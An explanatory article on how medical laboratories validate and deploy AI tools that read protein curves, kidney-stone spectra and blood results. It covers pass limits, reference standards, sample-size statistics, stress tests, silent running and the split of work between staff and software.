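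A laboratory can look for such problems before they affect patients by working through nine steps in order: write the intended use, list the possible failures, choose a reference standard, collect local samples, set pass limits, run the test, stress-test the tool, run it silently, and decide whether to use it. The laboratory has to set the pass limits before the test because people who have seen the results tend to choose limits the tool meets.

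### Intended use and possible failures

For a tool that reads protein curves, a laboratory might write this intended use: "Among curves from adults run on our current instrument, the tool marks those that need immunofixation. A specialist reads every curve before release." If staff instead released unmarked curves without reading them, the laboratory would need much stronger evidence of sensitivity.

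The evidence a tool needs also depends on its task. According to *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, a tool that estimates a quantity, such as the size of an M-protein, needs similar evidence to a measuring method. A tool that interprets existing results depends on how comparable those results are between laboratories. For a tool that supports laboratory operations, for example by detecting mix-ups, local validation and continued monitoring matter most. Lennerz, Salgado and colleagues (2023) add in *Diagnostic quality model (DQM)* that a laboratory should specify whether it expects a better test, a better procedure or a better service. A tool that reads curves no better than the staff may still speed up reports, but to show this the laboratory has to measure reporting time as well as accuracy.

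Staff can then list what could go wrong. Albert (2026) reports that Jansen Seheult, who directs AI in blood pathology at the Mayo Clinic, recommends anticipating failures that start before the measurement. For the curve tool, the list could include a burst-cell sample, a spike from a myeloma drug, a small M-protein hidden in the beta region, a file that fails to transfer, and a technician who takes "not marked" to mean "normal". Next to each failure, staff can write how much harm it would do, who would notice, and how they will test for it. Some failures, like the technician's misunderstanding, are unrelated to the model's accuracy and would never show up in a test on stored curves.

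### Why past readings are a weak reference standard

The easiest test is to run the tool on last year's samples and count how often it agrees with the reports. Suppose 1,000 old curves contain 100 M-proteins, of which the staff found 80. A tool that matches every report, including the 20 misses, gets a perfect score, while a tool that finds all 100 M-proteins has the extra 20 counted as false alarms. Agreement with past reports can therefore show that a tool reads curves much as the staff did, but not that it reads them better.

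*Supervised machine learning model for serum protein electrophoresis data interpretation* (2026) describes networks that developers in Hong Kong tested against the readings of one or two pathologists. This comparison can't reveal an M-protein that both the pathologists and the networks missed, however high their agreement. Elfert and colleagues instead used immunotyping, a more specific follow-up test that serves the same purpose as immunofixation. Immunotyping is a much better reference standard, but it is imperfect because it detects M-proteins only down to about 0.25 g/L, compared with 0.1 g/L for immunofixation, and a pathologist has to interpret the result by eye.

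Where no definitive test exists, two experts can read each sample separately, without seeing the tool's answer, and a third can settle their disagreements. The laboratory should record how often the first two disagreed. If they disagreed on 10% of samples, a difference of two percentage points in accuracy between two tools is very weak evidence that one is better.

A common shortcut is to run the definitive test only on samples where the tool and the staff disagree. This favours the tool, because each disagreement already counts as an error by the tool and the test can only turn errors into successes. Samples in which both missed an M-protein never get the test and still count as correct normal readings. Running the definitive test on a random share of the samples where they agree reduces this bias.

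William Jeck, a pathologist at Duke University, told Albert that it isn't obvious whether to compare an algorithm with a person, or a person using the algorithm with a person working without it. The choice usually depends on how the tool will be used. If a specialist will read every curve with the tool's marks on the screen, the laboratory needs to know how accurately the specialist reads with and without them. The tool's own score doesn't measure this, since the specialist may ignore correct marks or accept wrong ones.

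### How many samples, and which ones

It helps to collect two sets of samples: an unselected run of routine samples, which shows how many alerts the tool will raise in normal work, and a set of the rare and borderline cases from the list of failures. The laboratory should report the results for each set separately, because adding 50 samples with difficult M-proteins to the routine set would change the share of alerts that are correct, and adding 50 with obvious M-proteins would make the tool look more sensitive than it is.

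The samples also have to be new to the tool. Shannon Haymond, who helped to write international recommendations on machine learning in laboratories, warns about data leakage in Clinical Chemistry Podcast's *Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2023). Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into the training. This can happen if one patient's January sample is in the training set and the same patient's March sample is in the test set. The model may then recognise the patient's usual pattern instead of the disease. A laboratory that sent old samples to the supplier to adapt the tool can't use those samples to test it.

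A result of "no misses" needs particular care. If a tool misses a share *p* of all cases, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A tool that misses nothing in 300 cases could still have a true miss rate of about 1%, because a tool with that rate would have about a 5% chance of missing none of them (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Under the rule of three, when there are no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases. A laboratory therefore needs 60 cases without a miss to rule out a miss rate above 5%. A single miss in 300 cases raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

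A tool's miss rate can be estimated only from samples that contain the disease. At the University of Texas Medical Branch, the pathologist Harshwardhan Thaker and colleagues tested software for detecting prostate cancer on 318 tissue slides (Albert, 2025). The software rated none of the cancers as low probability. But only 104 of the slides contained cancer, so the miss rate could still be about 3%, or higher if several slides came from the same patient. That is acceptable for the hospital's intended use, in which pathologists still examine every slide.

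The two headline figures from this test also come from different thresholds. Sensitivity was 100% when a rating of either "medium" or "high" counted as a detection, while specificity was 99% when only "high" counted. At the "high" threshold, sensitivity was 91%. At the "medium" threshold, specificity could be much lower than 99%, but the article doesn't give it. A laboratory should fix one threshold and report both figures for it.

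Real cases can take a long time to collect. If 6% of samples contain an M-protein, a laboratory would have to test about 5,000 random samples to find 300 that do. It can shorten this by searching its archive for confirmed cases, as long as it doesn't choose only the obvious ones.

### Setting pass limits

A laboratory should set numerical pass limits according to the tool's intended use. For a tool that only marks curves for a specialist, it might accept a sensitivity of 85% if false alarms stay below 5%. For a tool that decides which curves nobody reads, it might require the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 95%, with no missed M-proteins over 5 g/L. These figures are illustrative. BIVDA, the trade association for British diagnostics companies, published a rationale for a planned international standard. According to that rationale, no best-practice guidelines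 existed for acceptance criteria or initial validation of AI in medical laboratories.

A laboratory can reasonably base the acceptable miss rate on its current performance. If two experienced readers miss 10% of small M-proteins, a tool that misses 8% may be an improvement, but a 2% limit would exclude it. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, which reports the development of an automatic release system for blood counts, used another approach. The study fixed high-sensitivity settings in advance, then examined how many results the system held back, what it missed and how much manual review remained. This approach suits a laboratory that knows how many misses it can tolerate but not how much work the tool will save.

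### A worked test: 1,000 protein curves

Elfert and colleagues trained several models on 68,722 protein curves from a laboratory in Oslo and tested the best one, a random forest, on 1,000 more. The model flagged 62 of the 69 curves in which immunotyping had found an M-protein, and raised two false alarms among the other 931. Its accuracy was 99.1%, its sensitivity 89.9% and its specificity 99.8%.

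The accuracy is the least useful of these numbers, because a model that never flagged anything would have reached 93.1%. The sensitivity is more informative but depends on only 69 cases. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, is about 80% to 95%, so the model could plausibly miss anywhere from one M-protein in 20 to one in five. It would fail the strict limit suggested above for leaving curves unread, but would easily pass for marking curves that a specialist reads anyway.

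Ten experienced pathologists and technicians read the same 1,000 curves. The counts marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Reader | M-proteins missed, of 69 | False alarms, of 931 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, standard threshold | 7 | 2 |
| Model, lower threshold | 4 | 3 |
| Model, set for very high sensitivity | 1 | about 220 |
| Average expert | about 4 | about 103 |
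| Most sensitive expert | 0 | about 109 |

Elfert and colleagues conclude that the model outperformed the experts. It raised far fewer false alarms, but at the standard threshold it missed slightly more M-proteins than the average expert. That difference was only three cases and could easily be chance. The lower threshold seems to give both few false alarms and few missed M-proteins, but it was scored on the same 1,000 curves that revealed this advantage. A laboratory that wants to use it should test it on new samples.

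The last row is the most relevant for anyone who wants to stop reading curves. One technician found all 69 M-proteins. The model could have matched that only by flagging all 1,000 curves, because it scored at least one curve with an M-protein as low as the lowest-scoring normal curve. All seven M-proteins that the model missed at its standard threshold lacked a clearly visible peak.

The experts also worked in unusual conditions, so the test is better evidence about the model than about how well people do this task. They had no time limit but took an average of 26 minutes for all 1,000 curves, or about 1.6 seconds per curve. They saw only the graph and had to choose whether to recommend immunotyping. In routine work, a specialist who is unsure can look for longer and check the patient's earlier results and the doctor's question.

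The study also leaves out the patients a tool could help most. The Oslo laboratory ran more than 500,000 protein curves during the study period, but only samples with immunotyping could be included. Staff ordered immunotyping when the doctor's request pointed to an M-protein or when a technician noticed something irregular. M-proteins that nobody suspected are therefore missing from both the training and the test data. A laboratory could fill some of this gap by running immunotyping on a few hundred randomly chosen curves that looked normal. It should run its own test in any case, because all the study's data came from the laboratory where the model was trained.

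### When the error is rare

Tubes that contain the wrong patient's blood are a harder problem because they are dangerous but so rare that even a very specific tool produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 tubes hold the wrong blood and a tool detects 90 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 correct tubes, so only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, or 8%, are correct. If its specificity is 99.9%, it produces about 100 false alarms, and 47% of the alerts are correct.

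The real error rate may be lower still. In the Clinical Chemistry Podcast episode *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood* (2025), Brendan Graham, a data scientist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, cites an estimate of about one tube in 3,500. The table shows how this rate affects the performance of a tool with 90% sensitivity.

| Tubes with the wrong blood | Correct alerts at 99% specificity | Correct alerts at 99.9% specificity |
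|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 3,500 | 2.5% | 20% |

The first row matters because developers often train and test models on data in which half the samples are errors. Graham and his colleagues trained their model this way because a model trained on almost no errors learns little about them. They created each error by taking two children who had blood counts at about the same time in the same department and replacing one child's results with the other's. But they then tested the model on a second set in which errors were rare.

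The results of that second test depended heavily on the threshold. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that the share of correct alerts ranged from 1% to 67% for blood counts that included the types of white cell, and from 1% to 75% for those that did not. Depending on the threshold, the same model could therefore raise 99 false alarms for every real error it caught, or one false alarm for every two real errors. A supplier could truthfully quote either figure. Clinicians at the hospital told Graham they would pay attention only if at least about 20% of alerts were correct. He says the model reached that level while missing very few errors or none, though the errors were simulated.

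Simulation is hard to avoid, because to collect 300 real mix-ups at a rate of one in 3,500, a laboratory would need to examine more than a million tubes and know which patient each came from. But swapping two children's results on paper may not reproduce the mix-ups that happen on a ward, where tired staff may be more likely to confuse patients with similar names or neighbouring beds.

Graham's group had an unusual way to check the model against real errors. The hospital had earlier introduced bedside barcode scanning, which reduces mix-ups. When the researchers ran the model on old results, it flagged likely mix-ups at roughly the expected rate in results from before the change and none in results from after it. With more data, the later rate rose above zero but was still clearly lower than the earlier one. This is good evidence that the model detects something real, though it doesn't show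 which individual alerts were correct.

The Australian blood count study mentioned earlier, in which 12 of 110 alerts were correct, could confirm individual errors. *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection* (2023) reports that the researchers tested the five most suspicious samples each week for blood group and other red cell markers, which don't change from week to week. All the samples had already passed the laboratory's routine checks. The quota of five kept the work manageable but also largely determined the share of correct alerts. A quota of two might have given a higher share but found fewer errors.

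Nobody tested the samples that the model didn't select, so the number of missed errors is unknown. Twelve errors in 38,187 blood counts is about one in 3,200, close to the estimate Graham cites. The model may have found most of the errors, or mix-ups may be more common than the estimate suggests.

### Stress tests

In a stress test, staff deliberately change the input to see how the tool responds. They can do most of this with stored results and a spreadsheet if the supplier gives them a test copy of the software.

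A useful test is to apply small shifts in calibration, the setting that converts an instrument's signal into a concentration, because it can move a little with a new batch of reagent. Yesil, Talli and colleagues, in *Impact of analytical bias on machine learning models for sepsis prediction*, applied such shifts to a model that uses the blood count and the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a measure of inflammation based on how fast red cells settle. Their data came from 104 outpatients and 107 patients on wards for acute inflammatory illness. They tried 26 combinations of shifts in white cells, platelets and sedimentation rate, all within limits that laboratories normally accept. The AUC was 90.6% on the original data and 87.8% with the worst combination, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

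This is only mildly reassuring. With so few patients, the confidence interval for the worst combination ran from about 76% to 97%, so a real loss of performance could have gone unnoticed. AUC is also a poor measure for this purpose because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every white cell count rises by 7.7%, a patient with 11.3 moves to 12.2 and crosses an alert limit of 12. But all patients keep their rank, so the AUC of the white cell count alone doesn't change. A laboratory that repeats this test should keep its threshold fixed and count how many patients switch from "no alert" to "alert" or back.

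Missing values need a separate test, in which staff delete results one at a time and see how the software responds. It may reject the sample, fill in an average, or treat the gap as a zero, which could produce a confident but absurd answer. Missing results can also make a model look better than it is. MLO's *Could machine learning be used as a diagnostic aid?* describes a model for rare hormone-producing tumours that seemed to improve when it received more test results. Its developers found that much of the improvement came from which follow-up tests doctors had ordered, and doctors order those tests when they already suspect the tumour. To check for this, developers can replace every value with "measured" or "not measured" and run the model again. If it still performs well, its predictions partly reflect the doctors' suspicions.

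The simplest test is to enter a result in the wrong unit. An HbA1c of 6.5% is the same as 48 mmol/mol, so staff can enter 48 where the tool expects a percentage. A good tool rejects the value as impossible. A D-dimer result in the wrong unit is harder to catch because it still looks plausible. For some hormones, including insulin, Carobene and colleagues warn that no universal conversion factor exists, because manufacturers' tests respond differently to the same molecule. The tool should reject any result for these hormones that comes without its unit and method.

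For curves and images, staff can shift the trace by a few positions, add noise, or darken the photograph. They should also repeat some unchanged samples. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a robot for sorting blood tubes that was correct in 99.98% of 5,000 attempts. The developers ran 1,000 tubes five times each, using seven prepared scenarios. The repeats show that the robot behaves consistently, but they are not equivalent to testing 4,000 more tubes. Prepared faults may also be easier to detect than those that occur in routine work.

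### Running silently, then deciding

After these tests, the laboratory can begin silent running, in which the tool processes live samples but its output is hidden from the people who read and release results. If they could see the output, their readings would no longer be independent, and comparing those readings with the tool's would be much less informative.

Silent running uses live samples, so it tests parts of the system that stored samples bypass. Seheult says the bottleneck at Mayo is fitting a model into the existing clinical workflow. Mayo's laboratories use more than 20 algorithms and have about ten times as many finished or in development. During silent running, staff can see whether every result reaches the tool, whether the answer comes back in time and for the right patient, and how many alerts arrive on a busy day. They can also count the alerts that would be correct but useless.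 At Emory University, staff largely ignored a model that detects bleeding in the brain because many of its alerts were for inpatients who had probably just had surgery and were expected to have some blood there.

The length of the silent run depends on what the laboratory wants to learn. A few weeks, preferably including a weekend and a change of reagent, may be enough to estimate the number of alerts. Finding rare errors takes far longer. The Australian study took 22 weeks to find 12, and it wasn't completely silent, since the alerts led to extra tests. Checking random unflagged samples works well for common findings but poorly for mix-ups. If 300 unflagged tubes all hold the right blood, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for the error rate among unflagged tubes, which is 35 times the rate that Graham cites. Staff can learn more by feeding simulated mix-ups into a test copy of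 the system.

The laboratory also needs a plan for serious disagreements between the tool and the specialist. If the tool marks a large spike on a curve that a specialist has just released as normal, it would be wrong to leave the report alone for the sake of the experiment. Someone outside the reading team can review such cases each day and ask for a second look. Staff should record each correction so that the comparison still uses the original reading.

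After testing, the laboratory compares the results with the limits it set at the start. If the tool passes, the laboratory can use it for the purpose it was tested for, with monitoring from the first day. A tool that fails may still suit a narrower purpose. For example, if it misses small M-proteins in the beta region but finds nearly everything else, a specialist can keep reading all the curves and use the tool only to put suspicious ones at the top of the list. If the laboratory changes the threshold to make the tool pass, it needs to test the adjusted tool on a new set of samples.

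### What the published guidance covers

None of the professional guidance sets a universal pass mark. The checklist by Carobene and colleagues, from the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM), adds six items to a general checklist for medical AI. Developers should:

- describe the measuring methods, instruments and units
- account for natural and measurement variation
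- record the context of each result, such as whether the patient was fasting
- explain how they made results from different methods comparable
- test the model on outside data and describe how similar those data are to the training data
- share their code and definitions where possible

The committee wrote the list for assessing studies, so it doesn't specify how many samples a laboratory should run, but it works well as a set of questions for a supplier. The fifth item is the most useful, because "external validation" can mean testing at a nearby hospital with the same analyser and similar patients. Carobene and colleagues want developers to compare the meaning of the data, the measuring procedures, and the numbers of patients and cases, and to exclude artificially generated samples from the external test.

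The 2023 recommendations from the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) cover a model from first idea to use, starting with when not to use machine learning. Haymond highlights the advice on data leakage and on looking beyond AUC when the condition is rare. Her co-author Stephen Master, who also worked on the Philadelphia model, stresses fairness. If one group of patients did worse in the past because they had poor access to care, a model may learn to predict that they are unlikely to benefit from treatment. A laboratory can look for such problems by comparing misses and false alarms between groups, although the figures for small groups will be very uncertain.

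The College of American Pathologists (CAP) is preparing a guide to the process from first idea to monitoring. In December 2025, Albert reported that CAP's AI committee would submit the guide to a journal in 2026. Until it appears, the closest substitute is a 2024 CAP paper with 15 recommendations for evaluating machine learning in pathology. The paper judged that there was too little evidence at the time for formal guidelines, but Matthew Hanna, who led the paper and chairs the committee, now thinks there is nearly enough. ISO is also drafting an international standard, *Medical laboratories*, which gives general principles for AI in this setting and is open for comment by national standards bodies.

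### What a small laboratory can do

According to Albert, CAP requires a laboratory to fully validate even a purchased tool that the US regulator has cleared. That requirement could prevent a hospital laboratory with six staff from ever using such a tool. British guidance offers the more practical principle that effort should be proportionate to the clinical risk. IBMS's *New validation guidance published for medical laboratories* (2026), from the professional body for biomedical scientists, announces a joint guide that follows this principle and covers AI systems. The guide itself, IBMS's *Validation guidance for medical laboratories*, distinguishes between confirming a manufacturer's claims under local conditions and validating a use that the manufacturer didn't intend.

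The two positions are closer than they sound, because a small laboratory can check much of what concerns Nicholas Spies, a member of CAP's AI committee, without repeating the manufacturer's work. He worries mainly about unusual samples, biases, changes in the patient population and later consequences. The manufacturer should supply the large accuracy study, the results for rare classes, and the tests with missing values and wrong units, since these depend mostly on the software and are the same for every customer. If it can't, the laboratory has a good reason to choose another product. *Management of in vitro diagnostic medical devices*, from the British regulator MHRA, notes that poor validation by manufacturers has sometimes left users to do the validation themselves.

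Each laboratory has to run its own samples on its own instrument, check that results reach the right record, and run the tool silently for long enough to count the alerts. It may be able to share the rest of the validation with other laboratories. LabMed's *New joint guidance supports safe and consistent validation of IVDs* reports a consensus that laboratories may use outside data to verify bedside testing devices if the data are relevant to their patients and intended use. It seems sensible to extend this to AI readers. For example, five hospitals with the same analyser and software version could pool their difficult samples and each do a short local check.

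When samples are scarce, the laboratory can limit what it allows the tool to do. If the laboratory can find only 30 confirmed M-proteins and the tool detects all of them, the tool could still be missing about one in ten. Such a test is enough evidence to let the tool suggest a second look at curves that a specialist reads anyway, but far too little to release the curves it doesn't mark without a specialist reading them.

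## Dividing data entry, checking and release between staff and tool

After validating a tool, a laboratory has to decide who does each of the tasks around it. Staff often keep four: preparing the sample, typing in or confirming the data, reviewing the cases the tool flags, and stopping wrong results. The first two determine what the tool receives, and the other two protect patients only if staff sometimes overrule the tool.

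Kidney stones show why preparation matters. Paul Jannetto, who co-directs the Mayo Clinic laboratory that analyses more than 90,000 stones a year, says about half of them need extra drying when they arrive. Water absorbs so much infrared light that it can hide the stone's own pattern, and leftover blood or tissue can make the stone look like protein. Drying at too high a temperature makes struvite, a type of stone caused by infections, lose ammonia and change composition. An AI reader receives only the spectrum, so it can't detect that someone overheated the stone, and the laboratory usually has no second stone to test.

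### How often people mistype a result

At the University of Washington, glucose meters in 60 clinics sent results to patients' records automatically, but the entries lacked the name of the doctor who had ordered the test. This caused a billing problem, so staff typed the same results in again by hand. Mays and Mathias (2019), in *Measuring the rate of manual transcription error in outpatient point-of-care testing*, compared 6,930 of these pairs and found that 260 typed values (3.7%) differed from the meter's.

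Most of the differences were small, but 37 typed values (0.5% of the total) were off by more than 20%. One staff member typed 132 mg/dL as 13, a level at which most people would be unconscious. The doctor suspected a typing error because the patient had no symptoms. In five cases, doctors copied the wrong value into their notes. Mays and Mathias found no apparent harm, but the correct value was also in the record, which wouldn't be true in a clinic that relied on typing alone.

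Sowan (2019), in *Transcription Errors of Blood Glucose Values and Insulin Errors*, studied an intensive care unit, where transcription errors do more damage. The error rate was 2.2% when technicians copied glucose values onto paper and 8.1% when nurses typed them into the electronic chart. As a result, 25 of 234 patients received a wrong dose of insulin at least once. Nurses typed the values because they couldn't wait for the meters to upload them, which happened only after someone put the meters in a docking station, on average eight hours after the test.

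A fertility laboratory in Hong Kong had a far lower error rate. Lam, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of precision of a paperless electronic input method*, found seven errors in 13,478 entries that passed through a paper form, or 0.05%. Part of the difference comes from counting errors per entry rather than per report. Each report had 23 entries, so the seven errors could have affected up to 1.2% of the 586 reports. The two technicians also knew that their entries were part of a study. With an electronic form that checked entries automatically, they made one error in 18,752 entries. During the learning period, however, they had made 11 errors in 6,432 entries with the electronic form, a higher rate than with paper. A laboratory that changes its data entry method and introduces an AI reader at the same time may therefore attribute early errors to the wrong change.

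### One number in two units

A correctly typed number can still mislead if its unit is missing. Laboratories report glucose in millimoles per litre (mmol/L) in some countries and in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) in others. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the conversion factor is 18:

5.5 mmol/L × 18 = 99 mg/dL

A fasting blood glucose of 5.5 mmol/L, or 99 mg/dL, is normal. If an AI system configured for mg/dL receives 5.5 without a unit, it will interpret a healthy person's result as almost no sugar in the blood. If 99 is read as mmol/L, it would equal 1,782 mg/dL, which is an extreme emergency.

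A simple range check would stop both of these, but it wouldn't stop a value of 25, because real patients can have a glucose of either 25 mmol/L (450 mg/dL), which is seriously high, or 25 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The first patient may need insulin, which could kill the second. The two cases can't be told apart from the number alone, so the unit has to accompany it from the instrument to the AI reader.

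Instruments can also display the wrong unit. An FDA recall notice describes Roche glucose meters that might display mmol/L instead of mg/dL. A user could then read their glucose as about 18 times lower than it was and repeatedly take sugar to treat low blood sugar they didn't have.

### Controls on data entry

Four controls prevent most of these errors, and each has a gap that another can partly cover.

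| Control | Error it can stop | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct interface from instrument to record | 132 typed as 13 | A fault in the transfer or unit conversion |
| Required unit with every number | A bare 25 | A wrong unit from a faulty meter |
| Range check | A glucose of 1,553 mg/dL typed for 153 | A glucose of 53 mg/dL typed for 153 |
| Patient matching by barcode and order | A result filed under another patient | Wrong blood in a correctly labelled tube |

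A direct interface is the most effective of the four, but it needs a range check. *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* (2026) describes a laboratory that reported 547.87 grams of protein in one day's urine from a 35-year-old woman, about twice the protein that all of her blood plasma would contain. The analyser had sent an alarm code with the result, and the code disrupted the automatic unit conversion in the laboratory information system. The doctor noticed the error because the number didn't fit the patient. A range check that rejected impossible values would have stopped the report earlier.

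Where staff must type data, the form can accept only digits and ask them to confirm unusual values. The form in Hong Kong also warned the technician when percentages that should add up to 100 did not. Mays and Mathias cite research on questionnaires in which typing everything twice only halved the error rate, from 2.02% to 1.01%.

To match patients, the software compares the identity on the sample with the one on the order and blocks the result if they differ. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* notes that laboratories may notice up to 85% of reported identification errors before the clinician sees the result. The true share is probably lower, because unnoticed errors go unreported.

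### The Mayo Clinic's two-person check

The Mayo Clinic's kidney-stone laboratory has published the fullest account of moving a reading task from people to software. Originally, one technologist read each infrared spectrum with the help of a program that searched a library of reference spectra, then typed the stone's composition into the laboratory information system. A second technologist checked the result before release. Laboratories often treat this second review as the standard protection against a colleague's mistake.

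In October 2020 the laboratory added an AI overread, a reading made after the human one to find results that need another look. *Artificial Intelligence for Kidney Stone Spectra Analysis* (Day, Erdahl and colleagues, 2023) reports on the first year. Twice a week, software compared the AI's reading of each spectrum with the result the two technologists had already released. If the readings disagreed, a technologist reviewed the spectrum again. Under the laboratory's existing guidelines, two readings agreed if they named the same substances and no percentage differed by more than 20 points.

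The AI and the technologists agreed on 73,388 of 81,517 spectra (90.0%), but gave exactly the same percentages for only 67.3%. Among the 8,129 disagreements, the reviewers found 62 wrong reports that two people had let through, or about one per 131 disagreements. The reviewers handled about 22 disagreements a day, so they found a wrong report roughly every six days.

One in 131 is a low yield, but it is about ten times that of a third person rereading every spectrum, who would have had to read about 1,300 to find each of these errors. The overread was less effective at protecting patients, because the AI ran only after release. The laboratory usually corrected a report within a day of discovering the error, but a doctor could already have acted on the wrong result.

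The overread also couldn't find errors the AI shared with the technologists, because nobody reviewed the spectra on which they agreed. Such errors are likely, since the AI had learned from earlier technologists' readings. Day and colleagues acknowledge that some of those readings were wrong.

In Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *New AI-augmented test refines kidney stone analysis*, Jannetto says that the AI caught typing errors and could prevent more errors than the two-person review. A direct interface would also have prevented the typing errors. The published results don't separate these from misread spectra. The data also don't establish that the AI could prevent more errors than the two-person review, because the study counted only errors found after release, and it is unknown how many mistakes the second technologist had corrected before then.

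### More errors found, not necessarily more made

In the year before the overread, the laboratory corrected 10 of its reports on 82,294 stones. In the overread year it corrected 78, a rate nearly eight times as high. A manager who saw only these totals might conclude that the staff had become careless.

| Who or what found the error | Year before | Overread year |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | 4 | 12 |
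| The patient's doctor | 6 | 4 |
| AI overread | not in use | 62 |
| Total | 10 | 78 |

The number of corrections depends on how many errors people make and what share of them are found, and the overread raised that share. If staff had made errors of this kind at the same rate in the earlier year, about 63 wrong reports from that year would still be in patients' records, and its total would be lower only because fewer errors were found.

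The increase in errors found by laboratory staff, from four to 12, is also misleading, because one slip while releasing results affected nine stones and was counted as nine errors. If it counts as one, the staff found four errors in each year.

A laboratory should therefore expect its recorded error rate to rise when it adds a good check. If a manager uses that rate to judge individual technologists, the technologists will have a reason to dismiss disagreements, and the overread will become less useful.

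### Auto-release and the 40% fall in errors

The laboratory later had the AI interpret spectra first. Staff still clean, dry and crush the stone, record its spectrum and send the spectrum to the AI. If the spectrum is common and meets set limits for quality and accuracy, the result goes straight into the laboratory information system. Jannetto says two technologists still review the rarer and more difficult spectra.

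Day, Rokke and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Kidney Stone Composition Analysis with Auto-Release*, compared the first six months of this arrangement with the same months a year earlier. Of 44,830 stones, 92% were eligible for AI interpretation, and the system auto-released 45% of those, or about 18,600 stones. That is 41% of the total, so people still reviewed most results. Efficiency improved by 20%, staff were more satisfied, and the average cost per stone fell by $0.23. This saved about $10,000 over the six months, which is small for a project that took more than four years.

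The researchers also report an "apparent" 40% reduction in incorrect results. They are right to be cautious, partly because there may have been very few errors. At the overread year's rate of correction, 44,830 stones would yield about 43 known errors, and a 40% reduction would leave 26. At the rate of the year before, the same reduction would be from about five errors to three, which could easily be chance.

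If no person looks at an auto-released result, the laboratory will probably discover an error in it only when a doctor questions the report. The recorded error rate could therefore fall even if the laboratory made just as many mistakes. Staff experience, the mix of stones and the typing step may also have changed between the two periods, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes.

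Such a comparison is more convincing when the errors that disappear are the ones the change should prevent. *Comprehensive improvements in the emergency laboratory test process based on information technology* reports 17 wrong results among 222,139 before a hospital improved its software and four among 259,651 afterwards. Thirteen of the original 17 were typing errors or invalid symbols. At least three of the later four came from problems with the blood, which better data transfer wouldn't fix. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes it plausible that the software change reduced the errors.

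A stronger study of auto-release for kidney stones would randomly assign eligible stones to auto-release or to two technologists during the same months, then have independent experts reread both groups. Because errors are so rare, detecting a fall from 10 to 6 per 10,000 with the usual 80% chance would require about 78,000 stones in each group, or more than a year and a half of Mayo's entire workload. A smaller laboratory can't realistically prove that auto-release lowers its error rate, but it can check that errors among the released results stay below a limit it has set.

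### Four ways to arrange the work

Mayo has used two of the four main arrangements, and its figures help in judging all of them.

| Arrangement | Staff time on reading | Errors most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Human first, then AI overread | More than before | Errors that the person and the AI share |
| AI first, then human confirmation | Less for every sample | Wrong AI answers that look plausible |
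| Auto-release of confident cases | None for released samples | Confident wrong answers |
| Full automation | None | Any wrong AI answer |

The safest way to begin is to have a person read each result first and the AI read it second. The person doesn't know the AI's answer, so the two readings are independent except for habits that the AI has learned from people. This takes more staff time, because staff do all their previous work and also review the disagreements, but it is worthwhile where a missed finding would do serious harm. Running the AI before results are released, which Mayo didn't do at first, would keep errors out of the released results instead of correcting them later.

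Having the AI interpret each result first and a person confirm it is attractive because it saves time on every sample and leaves a person's name on every result. But its safety depends on how often the person notices that the AI is wrong.

Auto-release saves the most time on the samples it covers, spares staff from token checks of easy cases, and lets them concentrate on the rest. The laboratory needs better evidence before it starts, because it relies on the AI's confidence to identify the cases that no one needs to review.

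Fully automating kidney stone analysis with the AI that Mayo tested in 2020–21 would have been a poor choice. It would have released 8,129 readings that conflicted with the technologists' reports, and the reviewers found the technologists' reports wrong in only 62 of those cases. Newer models may do much better, but even the later system sends difficult stones to people. Full automation is easier to defend where an error does little harm or a later test would expose it.

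### Setting the limit for auto-release

During Mayo's overread year, before the laboratory switched on auto-release, the software marked 32,273 stones (40%) as suitable for it, based on the model's confidence and on how well the spectrum matched a reference library. The AI's interpretations agreed with the technologists' for 98.7% of these stones.

That leaves 408 disagreements. Because the reviewers found only 62 wrong human reports that year, at least 346 of the AI's confident readings conflicted with a report that the reviewers let stand. These conflicts affected about 1.1% of the marked stones, compared with a known human error rate of about 0.1%. Some of the differences probably wouldn't have affected treatment, and the laboratory improved its models over several versions. Still, because the existing process rarely makes a known error, 98.7% agreement is less safe than it sounds.

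Agreement also varied widely by stone type. The AI matched the technologists on all 3,943 pure uric acid stones that met the limits, but on only 58 of the 105 stones that met them and contained 80% calcium phosphate and 10% each of two calcium oxalates. Pure uric acid and pure calcium oxalate monohydrate made up 79% of the marked stones but only 17% of the disagreements. A laboratory could therefore keep most of the saving by auto-releasing only a few well-understood types.

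To choose those types, it needs the results sorted by the AI's answer, because the software has only that answer when it determines whether to release a result. Mayo's published table seems to sort the stones by the technologists' answer. The table would therefore count a mixed stone that the AI labels pure with high confidence as an error on mixed stones, but the software would release it as pure.

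The best-known figures for ordinary blood tests come from an AI-assisted verification system developed by Zhu and colleagues, which Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe. The developers used 6,382 reports with 38 chemistry values and patients' demographic details. The best of their three models was a random forest. In a double-blind test in the working laboratory, the system passed 88.14% of reports, with a false-negative rate of 0.62%. The median time to a result fell from 89 to 68 minutes.

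The system saves time, but how safe it is depends on what the 0.62% is a share of. Suppose it handles 10,000 reports and passes 8,814. If 0.62% of the passed reports were wrong, about 55 wrong reports would go out. If 1,000 reports should have been held and the system passed 0.62% of those, about six would go out. A laboratory considering such a system should ask for the counts behind the percentage.

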